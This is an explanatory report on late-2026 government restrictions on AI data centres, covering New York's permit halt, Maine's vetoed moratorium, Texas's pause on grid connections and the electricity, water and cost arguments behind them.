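# Restrictions on AI data centres in US states and European cities, late 2026

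## The Reuters list and the ways governments restrict data centres

A data centre is a building full of computers that store data and run online services, including artificial intelligence (AI). Technology companies are building more and larger data centres for AI, and in 2026 some governments in the United States and Europe paused, limited or banned new projects. The news agency Reuters kept a running list of these restrictions. The November 5, 2026 edition included Amsterdam and cited electricity demand, water use and environmental impact as reasons for the restrictions.

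The subject grew quickly between editions of the Reuters list. *Factbox-A dozen US states weigh data center curbs; Maine governor vetoes bill* (2026), published on April 24, covered only bills and resolutions in US states. Maine had just come close to adopting the first statewide moratorium, a stop on new projects or permits for a set time, usually while officials write rules. Twelve other states had bills or resolutions, with proposed stops ranging from one year in New Hampshire to one lasting until July 2030 in Vermont. Of those twelve, only New York appeared in the July and August editions, because its governor had issued an executive order, which binds state agencies without a vote of the legislature.

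By summer the list had become international. *Where authorities are restricting data centres amid AI boom* (Aaj News, 2026) carried the July 14 edition, which had five entries. *Governments Around The World Are Putting the Brakes On New Data Centers* (Allwork.Space, 2026) carried the August 19 edition, which had nine. One of the four additions was Australia, whose government plans legislation in early 2027 on the location, power and water use of large data centres. The other eight entries are American or European. Their size thresholds are in megawatts (MW), which here measure the maximum power a data centre can draw.

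| Place | First listed | Measure | Status on August 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York State | July | One-year stop on certain state permits, 50 MW and above | In force |
| Maine | July | 18-month moratorium, above 20 MW | Vetoed |
| Monterey Park, California | July | Permanent ban, by popular vote | In force |
| Amsterdam | July | No new data centres or expansions until at least 2030 | In force |
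| Dublin | July | Freeze on new grid connections from 2021 | Lifted in December 2025, with conditions |
| Pennsylvania | August | Environmental, transparency and local-approval conditions | In force |
| Texas | August | Pause on grid connection approvals | In force |
| Denmark | August | Lowest priority for grid connections | Draft bill |

Only five of these eight measures were in force in August, so the number of entries is a poor count of active restrictions. Reuters also offered the entries as examples and left many restrictions out. The August edition listed only one US city, but *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) had reported two weeks earlier that most US states contained at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. Massachusetts is missing from both summer editions, although its governor had stopped taking applications for a data centre tax exemption in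 June. Neither edition lists a measure that works mainly through taxes, which suggests that Reuters was looking for measures that stop building or set conditions on it, and passed over those that make it more expensive.

Reuters opened the July and August editions with the same four reasons for restrictions: electricity costs, strained water supplies, scarce land and the burden on local communities. The individual entries cite these reasons unevenly. Strain on the electricity grid is the stated reason in Texas, Dublin and Denmark. Water comes up twice in August, as something Texas developers must report on and in the Australian plans, but no American or European entry gives it as the reason for the restriction. Reuters gave no specific reason for Amsterdam, though Hürriyet Daily News' *Data center battles marking politics worldwide* attributes the city's policy to limits on space and electricity.

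### Electricity, heat and water

Data centres long predate the current AI boom. The Rockefeller Institute (2026), a public policy research body in New York State, says they store and process data, house the network equipment that links servers to users, and keep backups. Demand for these functions grew over the past decade with cloud storage and cryptocurrency, then faster in the last two years with generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

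AI computing draws more power than conventional computing. A conventional server runs mostly on a general-purpose processor, which handles varied tasks a few at a time and may sit partly idle between requests. AI models need enormous numbers of simple multiplications, which run much faster on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations in parallel but draw much more power each. Training a model can keep thousands of GPUs busy for weeks, and operators pack them close together because they have to exchange results constantly. Once the model is in service, every answer takes further computation. An AI data centre therefore needs a great deal of electricity in one place, which is harder for a local grid to absorb than the same demand spread over a region.

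Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat, which the operator must remove continuously to keep the chips from slowing down and failing. Fans can blow air past the servers, but piping liquid to carry heat away works better when the chips are densely packed. Neither method necessarily uses much water. Most of the water is consumed when the heat leaves the site. Many data centres release the heat by evaporating water, which is then lost from the local supply and must be replaced. Designs that use outside air or refrigeration can avoid most of the evaporation, but they generally need more electricity in warm weather. A rule that limits only water or only electricity can therefore increase use of the other.

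The thresholds in the laws become easier to picture with some arithmetic. A megawatt measures the rate at which a site uses electricity at a given moment, while a megawatt-hour (MWh) measures an amount: one megawatt drawn for one hour. A year has 8,760 hours. A data centre drawing 50 MW, New York's threshold, without a break for a year would use

50 MW × 8,760 hours = 438,000 MWh.

Hürriyet Daily News equates the electricity use of Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio with that of about half a million US homes. The research group Epoch AI attributes 631 MW of computing capacity to the cluster, which gives roughly 790 homes per megawatt, or about 11 MWh per home per year. At that ratio, a 50 MW load, the New York threshold, running all year would use as much electricity as about 40,000 homes. Prometheus is more than twelve times that threshold.

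Real consumption is lower than this because operators leave spare capacity, fill new buildings with servers in stages, and see demand rise and fall through the day. If a 50 MW site averaged 70% of its maximum (an illustrative figure), it would use about 307,000 MWh a year, or as much as 28,000 homes. Grid operators must still be able to supply the maximum on the hottest afternoon or coldest evening of the year, when other demand is also high. The annual total is more useful for estimating the effect on household bills and emissions.

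Legislators have a practical reason to base thresholds on the maximum, because a developer has to state it before construction, whereas nobody knows the actual consumption until the site is running. In the state bills collected in the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026), thresholds range from 1 MW to 100 MW, and several bills have none. The term "hyperscale", for a very large data centre usually built for one big technology company, also has no agreed definition. The institute describes it as a site with at least 5,000 servers, New York's order ties the term to 50 MW, and the Dutch government has its own threshold. Any fixed threshold also encourages developers to stay just under it, as Microsoft did in the Netherlands by dividing one project into three towers.

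### Where a government can intervene

A developer needs a site, environmental permits, enough electricity, and taxes and power prices low enough for the project to be profitable. Governments can therefore intervene through land-use planning, environmental permits, grid connection, and taxes or prices. Different authorities usually control these, which largely explains why the measures on the Reuters list differ so much.

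In the United States, towns, cities and counties control most land-use planning. *Bans and Moratoriums*, a guide from the AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns for tighter control of the AI industry, describes how they can use this power to restrict data centres. They can pass an ordinance that prohibits new data centres or the expansion of existing ones, or they can use zoning, the rules on what can be built where. Where state law or local politics rules out a ban, they can add requirements to the approval process and reject applications that do not meet them. A moratorium in one county may push a project to a neighbouring county with weaker rules, so the AI Now Institute favours statewide or regional moratoriums.

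Local governments can also use their control to support construction, and states can take that control away. In spring 2026 the commissioners of Box Elder County, Utah, voted unanimously to advance a data centre project covering 40,000 acres, more than twice the area of Manhattan, despite local protests. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* describes both that vote and a West Virginia law that forbids counties and municipalities from limiting data centres "in any way". Other states have left local permitting in place but shortened the deadlines or narrowed the grounds for refusal.

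European municipalities have planning powers too, usually inside a national framework that gives central government more ways to intervene. The Dutch government confines hyperscale sites to two locations, but national intervention more often speeds projects up. In the United Kingdom, local authorities decide most applications, but BCLP's *Sectors in focus*, a law firm's guide, notes that larger projects may qualify for a decision by a government minister. Slaughter and May's *Power and place*, another law firm's survey of European regulation, finds comparable fast-track routes in France, Spain and Portugal. It also finds that these countries are tightening the obligations on fast-tracked projects.

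Environmental permits cover matters such as emissions from backup generators, water withdrawal and wastewater. US states issue many of them, some under federal law and some under their own. The federal government has left much of the policy on data centres to the states. According to the University of Colorado Boulder, the Environmental Protection Agency declared in June 2026 that it would set no nationwide standards for data centres, so rules on water and energy vary from state to state. In Europe, much of the environmental law comes from the European Union, and national, regional or local authorities apply it to each project.

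Officials must grant some permits once the applicant meets fixed conditions, but they can use their judgement to refuse a discretionary permit. New York has stopped issuing discretionary permits for large data centres. The order applies to proposed sites able to draw at least 50 MW, unless the state had already deemed certain permit applications complete (Randolph, 2026, *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*). Acting through permits let the governor stop projects without taking over local zoning.

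A grid connection, which American texts call interconnection, is the right to draw a stated amount of power from the electricity network. In the United States, a utility or regional grid operator grants it, and state energy commissions supervise much of the process. The Regulatory Review notes that in some states, the commission's authority over where large users connect gives it influence over where data centres are built. Utilities can also halt connections. A moratorium on new data centre connections to AEP Ohio's network lasted until July 2025. In Europe, a national grid operator or local network company usually makes the decision, under rules from a national regulator or parliament. Ireland's grid operator was responsible for the Dublin freeze, and Denmark's government wants to write the order of priority into law.

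For most projects, grid capacity is the hardest of the four points to get around, because a shortage can cover a whole region, while a developer refused by one town can try the next. The main way out is on-site generation, meaning power plants or batteries at the data centre, but that brings the developer back to environmental permits. Near Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI runs gas turbines to supply its Colossus 2 data centre. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026, alleging that the turbines lack permits and pollute nearby, predominantly Black communities. xAI is contesting the case. On-site generation can also be a condition of building, as it is under Dublin's new rules.

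Taxes and electricity prices seldom stop a project outright, but they can change whether it is worth building or who pays for the power lines and plants it needs. In the United States, state legislatures set most of the relevant taxes, local governments may add their own concessions, and state utility commissions approve electricity rates. Thirty-eight states offer data centres tax incentives, so a state that wants fewer data centres can start by withdrawing its own subsidy. Massachusetts has done this, according to the governor's office's *Governor Healey Halts Data Center Tax Incentive and Calls for Strict Guardrails* (2026). Utah has limited the tax subsidies that local governments may give to large data centres, and California has ordered a study of what data centres cost other electricity customers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against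 data centers*.

European governments generally set electricity taxes nationally, while regulators oversee the charges for using the network. A tax can steer construction without blocking it. In France, for example, data centres can pay a reduced rate of electricity tax if they follow good practice in areas such as efficient design, monitoring of consumption and cooling, according to *Energy Advisory* (2024), a briefing by the law firm HWG LLP.

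Many proposals combine several of these points. The Virginia bill on the April list would have barred localities from giving final approval to rezoning until a project met conditions on its grid connection. A Maryland bill would have prohibited construction until the legislature passed a law on placing data centres beside power plants. Wisconsin's draft called for a statewide planning authority and a ban on shifting data centres' energy and water costs onto households.

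The Trump administration's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence calls for faster data centre construction and asks lawmakers to override state AI laws. State data centre laws are arguably safe, because a presidential order of December 2025 exempted them from the planned override. But the same order told federal agencies to identify funding they could withhold from states with "onerous AI laws", and the Center for American Progress, a think tank, pointed out that this part has no such exemption. A state may therefore keep its legal authority to restrict data centres but risk losing federal money if it does so.

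## New York's one-year permit halt and Maine's vetoed moratorium

On July 14, 2026, New York became the first US state to halt permits for large data centres statewide. Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, which stops the Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) from issuing certain permits while the state studies the industry and prepares rules for it. The legislature had passed a broader moratorium in June, but Hochul had not signed it by early December. Maine's legislature had passed a moratorium in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because of a single project in a former mill town.

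### Which projects the New York order stops

According to a summary by the law firm Davis Polk, *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), the order covers facilities that house computing or telecommunications equipment for storing, processing or distributing data and that consume, or can consume, 50 MW or more. A site equipped for 60 MW therefore falls under the order even if it draws only 30 MW in its first years.

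Buildings on the same site or on adjoining sites count as one data centre. A developer therefore cannot avoid the 50 MW threshold by placing two 40 MW buildings side by side, the approach Microsoft took with its three Dutch towers. But sites in different towns count separately, and a developer can limit a single site to 49 MW. Davis Polk advises clients with early-stage projects to consider whether they can redesign them to stay below the threshold.

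Facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt. *New York State E.O. 62*, a section-by-section summary by ISOC LIVE, lists quantum computing and biomedical research among the exempt uses, along with Empire AI, a computing consortium that Hochul launched for AI research in the public interest. These exemptions depend on what the computers are used for, regardless of their load on the grid.

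For the sites it covers, the order stops only discretionary permits. DEC must hold applications for these permits, neither approving nor refusing them, for both new data centres and expansions. Davis Polk notes that developers can still get routine approvals, such as registrations or coverage under an existing general permit for water discharges. A general permit sets standard conditions for a category of activity, so a developer who meets them needs no individual decision. Local zoning and building permits also continue as before.

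In principle, a 200 MW project could go ahead on routine and local approvals alone. But a gas-fired power plant on the site, a large water withdrawal or construction in a wetland will usually require a permit that DEC can refuse. The headline of the Associated Press report by Izaguirre (2026), *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first to ban their construction*, is therefore too broad, although the halt may have much the same practical effect as a ban on most large projects.

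DEC can also require applicants to state in writing whether a project involves a data centre before it accepts their paperwork. Kosek and Lee (2026) argue in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, a note from the law firm Anderson Kill, that this power greatly extends the order's reach because DEC does not have to rely on how a developer labels a project. An application for generators or drainage might otherwise contain little information about the building they serve.

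### Pending projects and the end of the halt

A project already under way continues under the old rules if DEC had declared its application complete before July 14, and otherwise it must wait. "Complete" means only that DEC has enough information to begin judging the application, so a project can be exempt from the halt long before it is approved.

The order has no exemption for projects already under construction, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), another law firm's analysis. A developer who has poured foundations but still needs a discretionary permit may therefore have to stop work. The position on renewals of existing permits is less clear. Kosek and Lee find nothing in the order that stops renewals, but they warn that DEC could interpret it more broadly in its guidance, and they advise developers to ask the department.

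The halt lasts until the Department of Public Service (DPS), which staffs the state's utility regulator, submits a final Generic Environmental Impact Statement and its formal findings. The statement is generic because it covers the construction and operation of large data centres across the state, rather than a single project.

The one-year length of New York's halt is a target. The governor's office promised a pause of "up to one year" in the announcement that WebWire carried as *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers Launched by Governor Kathy Hochul*. But Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) finds no fixed deadline in the order itself. Kosek and Lee write that the final statement is due within 12 months, but they also describe the one-year figure as a target and say that the halt lasts until the findings arrive, even if they are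 late.

It is also unclear what would end the halt. The governor's office said it would end once the state had finalised its standards for data centres, but the law firms tie its end to the impact statement. That statement describes likely harms and ways to reduce them, but agencies normally have to turn its recommendations into binding rules separately. On the law firms' reading, permits could therefore resume before those rules exist.

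### What the state must do in the meantime

Hochul's main argument for halting permits was how fast demand was growing. As of May 2026, developers had requested nearly 12 gigawatts of grid connections for data centres in New York, and more than 8 gigawatts of that had joined the queue in 2025. The total is enough for about 240 data centres at the order's size threshold. By Foley's count, more than 130 data centres already operate in the state.

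Requests for grid connections are a poor forecast of electricity demand, because developers often make them for projects they never build. The order cites the risk that utilities will build lines and substations for data centres that are never completed, leaving other customers to pay for these stranded assets. Uncertainty about the 12 gigawatts weakens the argument that the grid will run out of power, but it is a further reason to make developers pay in advance.

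In February, the New York Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, opened a case on how large electricity users connect to the grid and how to make them pay their fair share (*Order Instituting Proceeding and Soliciting Comments*, 2026). Hochul's July order attached the environmental review to this case and gave the agencies several further tasks.

The commission issued a draft scope for the environmental review on September 17, listing the subjects the impact statement would cover. According to *New York data center review will examine utility costs, water and neighborhood impacts* (2026), from the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, these include electricity, groundwater, farmland, wildlife, noise, odour, lighting, public health and effects on disadvantaged communities. The study would also compare the proposed rules with taking no action.

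At the end of October, three and a half months into the halt, the commission had not yet accepted a final scope. The steps after that are a draft statement, public comments with at least one hearing, the final statement and the findings. Finishing by July 2027 looks possible but tight.

On October 16, State Senator Liz Krueger, Assemblymember Anna Kelles and 54 other legislators asked the state to extend the comment period on the draft scope, the first step of the review, to 120 days and to hold five public hearings. They argued that residents might not realise how much a technical case on "large loads" would matter to them. Counted from September 17, the 120 days would end in mid-January 2027. Because the halt has no end date, a longer review would also delay large projects further, which many of these legislators would presumably welcome.

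Environmental groups also object to the substance of the review. The commission's staff held a technical conference on October 28 about how to power large new users. According to Earthjustice, an environmental law group, the presenters assumed that fossil fuels would supply new data centres until 2035–2040. In a November 16 statement published by readMedia, *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (2026), the group said it had asked for a second conference, on renewable energy. If the state studies only fossil-fuelled options in detail, it will have little evidence for a stricter standard.

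The Community Investment Framework is guidance for towns that negotiate with developers. Empire State Development, the state's economic development agency, published it on September 15, three days after its 60-day deadline. The framework recommends that local governments seek at least $1 million for every megawatt of a project's utility demand, Ward (2026) reported for Reuters in *New York proposes $1 million per megawatt community investment for data centers*. For a 50 MW site, that comes to at least $50 million.

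The framework is voluntary, however, so a town can ask for less and a developer can refuse. The money could go into child care, schools, lower energy bills, broadband or wastewater treatment. Hodgson Russ' *New York State Issues Data Center Community Investment Framework Policy Outline* (2026) also lists the repair and reuse of derelict buildings. The order also called for guidance on local hiring and union labour.

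Because the formula is based on utility demand, a developer whose data centre generates much of its own power might argue for a smaller payment, even though people living near the generators would face more noise and exhaust.

Hope Knight, who heads Empire State Development, explained the payments by saying that data centres "are not major local job generators" and so have a different economic profile from manufacturing. Factories benefit their host towns largely through wages, but data centres employ few people once they are running, so their host towns have to benefit in some other way.

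The order requires DPS to consider, but not to create, a New York Grid Acceleration Fund. Data centres might have to pay in advance for grid improvements, help finance new clean electricity, and contribute to an insurance pool that would cover the cost if a developer cancelled a project after a utility had built for it. They might also have to join demand response schemes, in which large users cut their consumption when the grid is under strain. The department can consider the fund within its existing case on grid connections.

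**Grid connections.** DPS had 60 days to form a working group on connecting data centres. The group is to apply "beneficiary pays", meaning that whoever needs a new line or power plant pays for it. The department also had to call together the owners of the state's transmission lines and review how they estimate the effects of large new users. A report to the commission was due within 90 days, or by October 12. Davis Polk treats this as the working group's report, while ISOC LIVE links it to the review of the transmission owners' methods. It is unclear whether the department met these deadlines.

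New York's Department of Environmental Conservation has until July 2027 to report on whether its rules for large water withdrawals reflect data centres' actual water use. It may recommend new regulations or only better reporting.

### The bill that the order replaced, for now

The legislature had passed its own moratorium, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, on June 4. Advocates had sought a three-year ban, and Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie called the bill a compromise, according to WAMC's *New York to adopt nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026). The bill combined several earlier ones, and the permit halt is only a small part of it.

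| | Executive Order 62 | Responsible Data Center Development Act |
|---|---|---|
| Size covered by the halt | 50 MW and above | 20 MW and above |
| Approvals stopped | Discretionary DEC permits | All DEC permits, registrations and licences |
| Projects under way | Exempt if DEC had declared the application complete | Exempt if construction has started |
| Length of the halt | Until the final study and findings | One year |
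| Deadline for the study | None fixed | 18 months |
| Grid costs | DPS considers a fund | Separate rates for large data centres |
| Community payments | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Renewable electricity | No quota | One third from 2030, 90% from 2040 |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Passed, unsigned |

The act is broader on most points, but the order is stricter on two. The act would let a developer who had started building continue without a complete application. Its halt would also expire after a year, while DEC would have 18 months to finish its study, so the state might have to resume issuing permits six months before it had the results. Hochul's order avoids that gap, but its end date is uncertain.

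The act's rules on electricity prices could outlast either halt. Utilities normally spread much of the cost of a new line or substation across many customers. The text published by the New York State Senate would put data centres of 20 MW or more in their own rate class, which would have to bear the full cost of serving them. Similar rules would apply to water. Utilities would have until June 2030 to fully implement the new rates.

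A second provision of the act would have the commission calculate how much of any increase in wholesale electricity prices comes from large data centres and charge it to them. Heavy new demand can raise prices for everyone, even when the data centre has paid for its own connection, and most schemes that make developers pay do not cover this. The provision would be difficult to carry out because the commission would have to estimate what prices would have been without the data centres, and any estimate would depend on contestable assumptions about fuel costs, weather and other demand.

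The act would also apply to existing data centres. Those with a peak load of 5 MW or more would have to get a third of their electricity from renewable sources in 2030–2034, two thirds in 2035–2039 and at least 90% from 2040. Existing operators would have two years to meet new efficiency goals. Burns (2026) reports in *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation that could impact existing facilities* that sites with water-intensive cooling might also be affected. Established operators unaffected by the governor's order therefore have good reason to oppose the act.

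Developers of new large sites would also have to hold and pay for a public hearing in the host community at least three months before DEC issued a permit. They would have to give residents projections of energy and water use and a list of the tax incentives they had sought or received. They would have to fund a programme of home energy upgrades, local infrastructure and water protection. Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* adds that builders would have to pay prevailing wages, take on apprentices and use American iron and steel.

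Hochul had been sceptical of a statewide halt. Shortly before the vote, she said she believed the matter should be left to municipalities, according to Inside Climate News. By mid-July she had chosen to impose a statewide halt herself. Her staff called the bill complicated and told reporters that an order was the fastest way to act while talks with the legislature continued. Foley notes that lawyers have compared this to her handling of congestion pricing, a charge for driving into central Manhattan, in 2024, when she also used executive action to change a policy the legislature had passed.

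Supporters of the act renewed their campaign after voters re-elected Hochul in November. In the petition *Gov Hochul* (2026), NY Renews, a coalition of climate groups, urges her to sign it before the end of the year. The bill was still on its way to her desk on December 2, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (2026). State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who had pushed a moratorium bill through the legislature, spoke at a rally that day.

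A delay of this length is ordinary in New York, where the legislature often sends bills to the governor months after passing them. According to the law firm Mintz (2026), a bill delivered after the legislature has adjourned fails if the governor vetoes it or leaves it unsigned for 30 days, so Hochul would have to sign this one for it to become law. If she signed it in December, the act's moratorium would run until December 2027, regardless of when the order's halt ended, and would cover sites as small as 20 MW.

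If Hochul vetoed the bill, legislators would need two thirds of each house to override her. TechInformed's *New York may temporarily freeze new large data centers* reports that the Senate vote in June was 43 to 17. Two thirds of the Senate's 63 seats is 42, so supporters had one vote to spare. Some of them might well hesitate to vote against a governor who has just won another term, so legislators have limited leverage if Hochul wants changes.

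### Objections to the New York halt

President Trump criticised the order as harmful to the US economy, according to Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The property publication Bisnow reported that the order halted $10 billion of development, in *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). Both points have some force, since a project that waits a year may lose its financing or its customer. But some of the halted development may go ahead later in New York or move to another state, so the lasting loss to the state is probably less than $10 billion, and the loss to the country smaller still.

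Hochul replied that the growth of data centres threatened to "hike up utility bills" and deplete natural resources, and that New Yorkers should gain when companies succeed in the state. She also wants the legislature to repeal sales tax exemptions for very large data centres. A temporary halt delays developers, but Hochul prefers that to letting them connect first and arguing afterwards about who pays. The argument is strongest for power lines and substations, which other customers may have to pay for over decades once a utility has built them.

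Other opponents say the harms are overstated. *Data Centers in New York* (2026), by the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which campaigns against restrictions, puts data centres' share of the state's water consumption in 2025 at 0.2%. If the figure is right, New York's existing data centres are no serious burden on the state's water as a whole. It does not show how 12 gigawatts of new sites would affect that water, or whether one large site could strain a small town's supply.

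The largest developers have been more guarded in public. When Reuters asked about the $1 million guideline in September, Microsoft declined to comment, and Amazon, Meta and Google did not immediately respond. They may have little to gain from a public fight. Ward cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which only one in three Americans approved of how fast data centres are being built, and most said they would oppose one in their own community.

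Jones Day suggests that companies may consider challenging moratoriums in court. The order is arguably more vulnerable to such a challenge than the act would be. State law sets deadlines for DEC's permit decisions, and a governor cannot change a statute by executive order. A developer could argue that Hochul has suspended duties that only the legislature can suspend. The state could answer that DEC is waiting for information it needs to judge the applications. Signing the act would largely remove this dispute, because the legislature would have authorised a halt.

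### Maine's veto

Maine came close to a moratorium almost three months before New York acted. Its bill, LD 307, covered data centres of 20 MW or more and would have lasted about 18 months, until November 2027. It would have gone further than Hochul's order by stopping local governments, as well as state agencies, from issuing permits.

The bill would also have created a Data Center Coordination Council to study the industry. Maine Conservation, which supported the bill, says in *Governor Mills Vetoes Bill to Pause Large-Scale AI Data Center Development* (2026) that the council was to recommend ways to protect consumers from higher electricity costs and limit damage to land and water. Maine had only nine data centres at the time, so the moratorium was largely preventive.

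Governor Mills, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill on April 24, though she wrote that a moratorium was "appropriate" because of the effects of massive data centres on electricity rates and the environment in other states. Her office's statement, *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, says she would have signed the bill if it had exempted one project in the town of Jay.

Jay, about 60 miles north of Portland, lost its paper mill, the Androscoggin Mill, in 2023. In her veto letter, quoted in E&E News' *Maine Gov. Mills vetoes data center moratorium bill*, Mills wrote that other attempts to redevelop the site had failed and that the town had then worked for two years on a $550 million data centre. The town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce supported the plan. Tony McDonald, who is involved in the project, said the moratorium would stop it.

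The economic case rests mostly on the developer's own figures, which Energy Connects' *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* reports as up to 1,000 construction jobs and 150 permanent ones. That is about $3.7 million of investment per permanent job, which fits Knight's remark that data centres employ few people. Still, 150 jobs matter more in a small town that has lost its mill than in a large city, and the building might otherwise have stood empty.

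Developers also promised significant tax revenue. A town can tax a data centre's buildings and equipment regardless of how many people work there. Jay's gain would depend on the value of that property and on any tax concessions the developer receives.

Mills also argued that Jay would avoid the harms that prompted the bill. In a letter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*, she wrote that the developers planned to reuse the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment. Her argument is reasonable on infrastructure, since a paper mill needs a strong grid connection and plenty of water, but weaker on electricity rates. Reusing a connection can save the cost of new lines, but somebody still has to generate the power, and a large new buyer can raise its price.

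Legislators had debated exemptions for proposed projects in Jay and Sanford, but rejected an amendment that would have let the Jay project continue. Representative Melanie Sachs, the bill's sponsor, called the veto "simply wrong", according to Route Fifty's *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban* (2026). An exemption for Jay alone would have been hard to defend to other towns with empty mills. A general cut-off based on how far a project has progressed, like New York's, might have spared the Jay project without naming it, depending on which permits it already had.

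The veto was politically awkward for Mills, who was trailing Graham Platner in the Democratic primary for the US Senate, because nearly all Democratic legislators had backed the bill. But its supporters were well short of the two thirds they needed to override her, and according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026), the veto had probably killed the bill in its current form. Mills said she would still create a council by executive order to study data centres, but without the halt that was supposed to give the study time to work.

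### Moratorium bills in other states

Legislators elsewhere introduced many bills and passed very few. The Rockefeller Institute first described moratorium efforts in seven states, including Maine and New York, and by June 8 had counted eight more, for a total of 15. Proposals to restrict or regulate the industry in other ways were far more common. Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data Center Moratorium* mentions more than 300 bills related to data centres.

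A Georgia bill would have barred local governments from permitting data centres of any size until December 2028. It was still listed as "introduced" in June, after the legislature's regular session had ended in spring, so it had run out of time to pass.

Moratorium bills have failed in other states partly because most legislatures meet for only a few months a year, and a bill that does not leave committee by spring usually has to wait for the next session. Moratoriums are also politically vulnerable, as Maine showed, because a statewide halt includes towns that want a data centre. Their representatives have strong reason to seek an exemption or vote no. A bill that makes developers pay more of the cost of electricity divides towns less.

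Governors and legislators also had milder options that let them respond to angry electricity customers without turning investment away. Some states, like the White House, have preferred non-binding pledges in which developers agree not to shift costs onto local communities. Republicans in the US House planned legislation in September to limit how much data centre expansion raises electricity bills.

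Hochul's order may encourage other governors to act alone. Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026) described it as a possible model because she could halt permits immediately and keep negotiating over a law. The November 3 elections came too late to revive most of the failed bills in 2026. In most states, the new legislature first meets in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce their moratoriums.

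## Texas's pause on grid connection approvals

Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered a pause on grid connection approvals for large data centres on August 3, 2026, three weeks after New York halted permits for them. The pause was to last until the state had audited the projects waiting to connect. It affected much more planned construction than New York's did. Only Virginia has more data centres in operation than Texas, and developers plan to build a quarter of the country's new AI infrastructure there, according to *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026).

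Abbott's directive was a letter to the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid that serves most of the state, and the Public Utility Commission (PUC), which regulates utilities and oversees ERCOT. They had to carry out "a comprehensive verification and audit" of every data centre in the connection process "before any additional data centers are approved to move forward" (quoted in Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban*, 2026). They also had to refuse a connection to any project that failed to meet their requirements.

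*Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) gives no minimum project size or end date. ERCOT set the minimum size itself. In a presentation to the PUC on August 20, ERCOT (2026) said it had stopped letting data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more energise (start drawing power). Factories and other large users could still do so.

Data centres between 25 and 75 MW can still connect through their local utilities. In April, 157 data centres and cryptocurrency mines of this size were waiting to connect, with a combined demand of 8,766 MW. A 60 MW data centre, which is large enough to fall under New York's halt, can therefore connect in Texas.

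### What developers must disclose

Abbott told the PUC and ERCOT to collect the following from each project:

- all state and local tax incentives, grants and other public money it receives or expects
- its projected annual and peak electricity use, and its progress on on-site generation or other ways to draw less from the grid
- its projected annual and peak water use, the sources of that water and the type of cooling
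- its measures to limit harm to neighbours, such as noise and light controls, distance from other properties, traffic improvements and emergency planning
- who owns and controls it

The announcement sets no limit on any of these, so it is hard to see how a project could fail on water or noise. ERCOT's audit plan includes an eligibility check for projects of 75 MW or more, covering matters such as contracts and control of the land. Projects that fail the check or do not reply will be disqualified from the current round of connections. A separate community impact review gathers information from projects of 25 MW or more, but the plan gives no grounds for refusing a connection because of what the review finds, so a developer who reports a very large demand for local water could apparently still pass. A confidential version of the report will identify projects that did not answer.

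### How a large user gets a connection

The 75 MW threshold comes from Senate Bill 6, a June 2025 state law. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, it requires users of that size to disclose information about their projects and to cut their consumption in some circumstances. On June 10, 2026, Abbott directed the PUC to make data centres pay the full cost of the electrical infrastructure they need. The August letter added the audit and the pause.

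Until this year, ERCOT studied each large project separately to see whether the grid could supply it. With many projects arriving at once, each new one could invalidate the study of another that was further along, and ERCOT then had to restart that study. It now studies eligible projects together. The PUC approved this method on June 18, less than seven weeks before the pause, and the first group is called Batch Zero. The dates below come from ERCOT's June explainer (2026) and the August presentation.

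| Step | What happens | Original date | Effect of the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Developer submits technical studies and documents | July 10, 2026 | None |
| Classification | ERCOT decides how to treat each project | August 7, 2026 | Provisional only until the eligibility check is complete |
| Batch study | ERCOT works out how much power each project can have | April 9, 2027 | Late, with no new date by August 20 |
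| Commitment | Developer provides financial security and proves control of the site | June 2027 | Depends on the study |
| Transmission plan | ERCOT publishes the grid upgrades needed | Autumn 2027 | Depends on the study |
| Stability assessment | ERCOT tests whether the grid stays stable with the project connected | Every quarter | ERCOT asked to keep admitting projects provisionally |
| Energisation | ERCOT lets the project draw power | Project by project | Stopped at 75 MW and above |

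A project's classification largely determines how long its developer has to wait. A project that had completed the earlier studies can count as "base load". It then keeps the capacity already allotted to it and can go on to a stability assessment. A "studied load" project has no guaranteed capacity, and after the batch study it may get all the power it asked for, some of it, or a place in a later batch. Projects that meet neither set of criteria have to wait for a later batch anyway, so the pause affects them less.

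Developers can improve their chances by building on-site generation, which reduces the grid capacity they need. They can also let ERCOT cut their power when nearby lines are overloaded, in return for using part of the grid before all the upgrades are ready. Both options are part of the batch process, so a project that still wants a grid connection cannot use them to avoid the pause.

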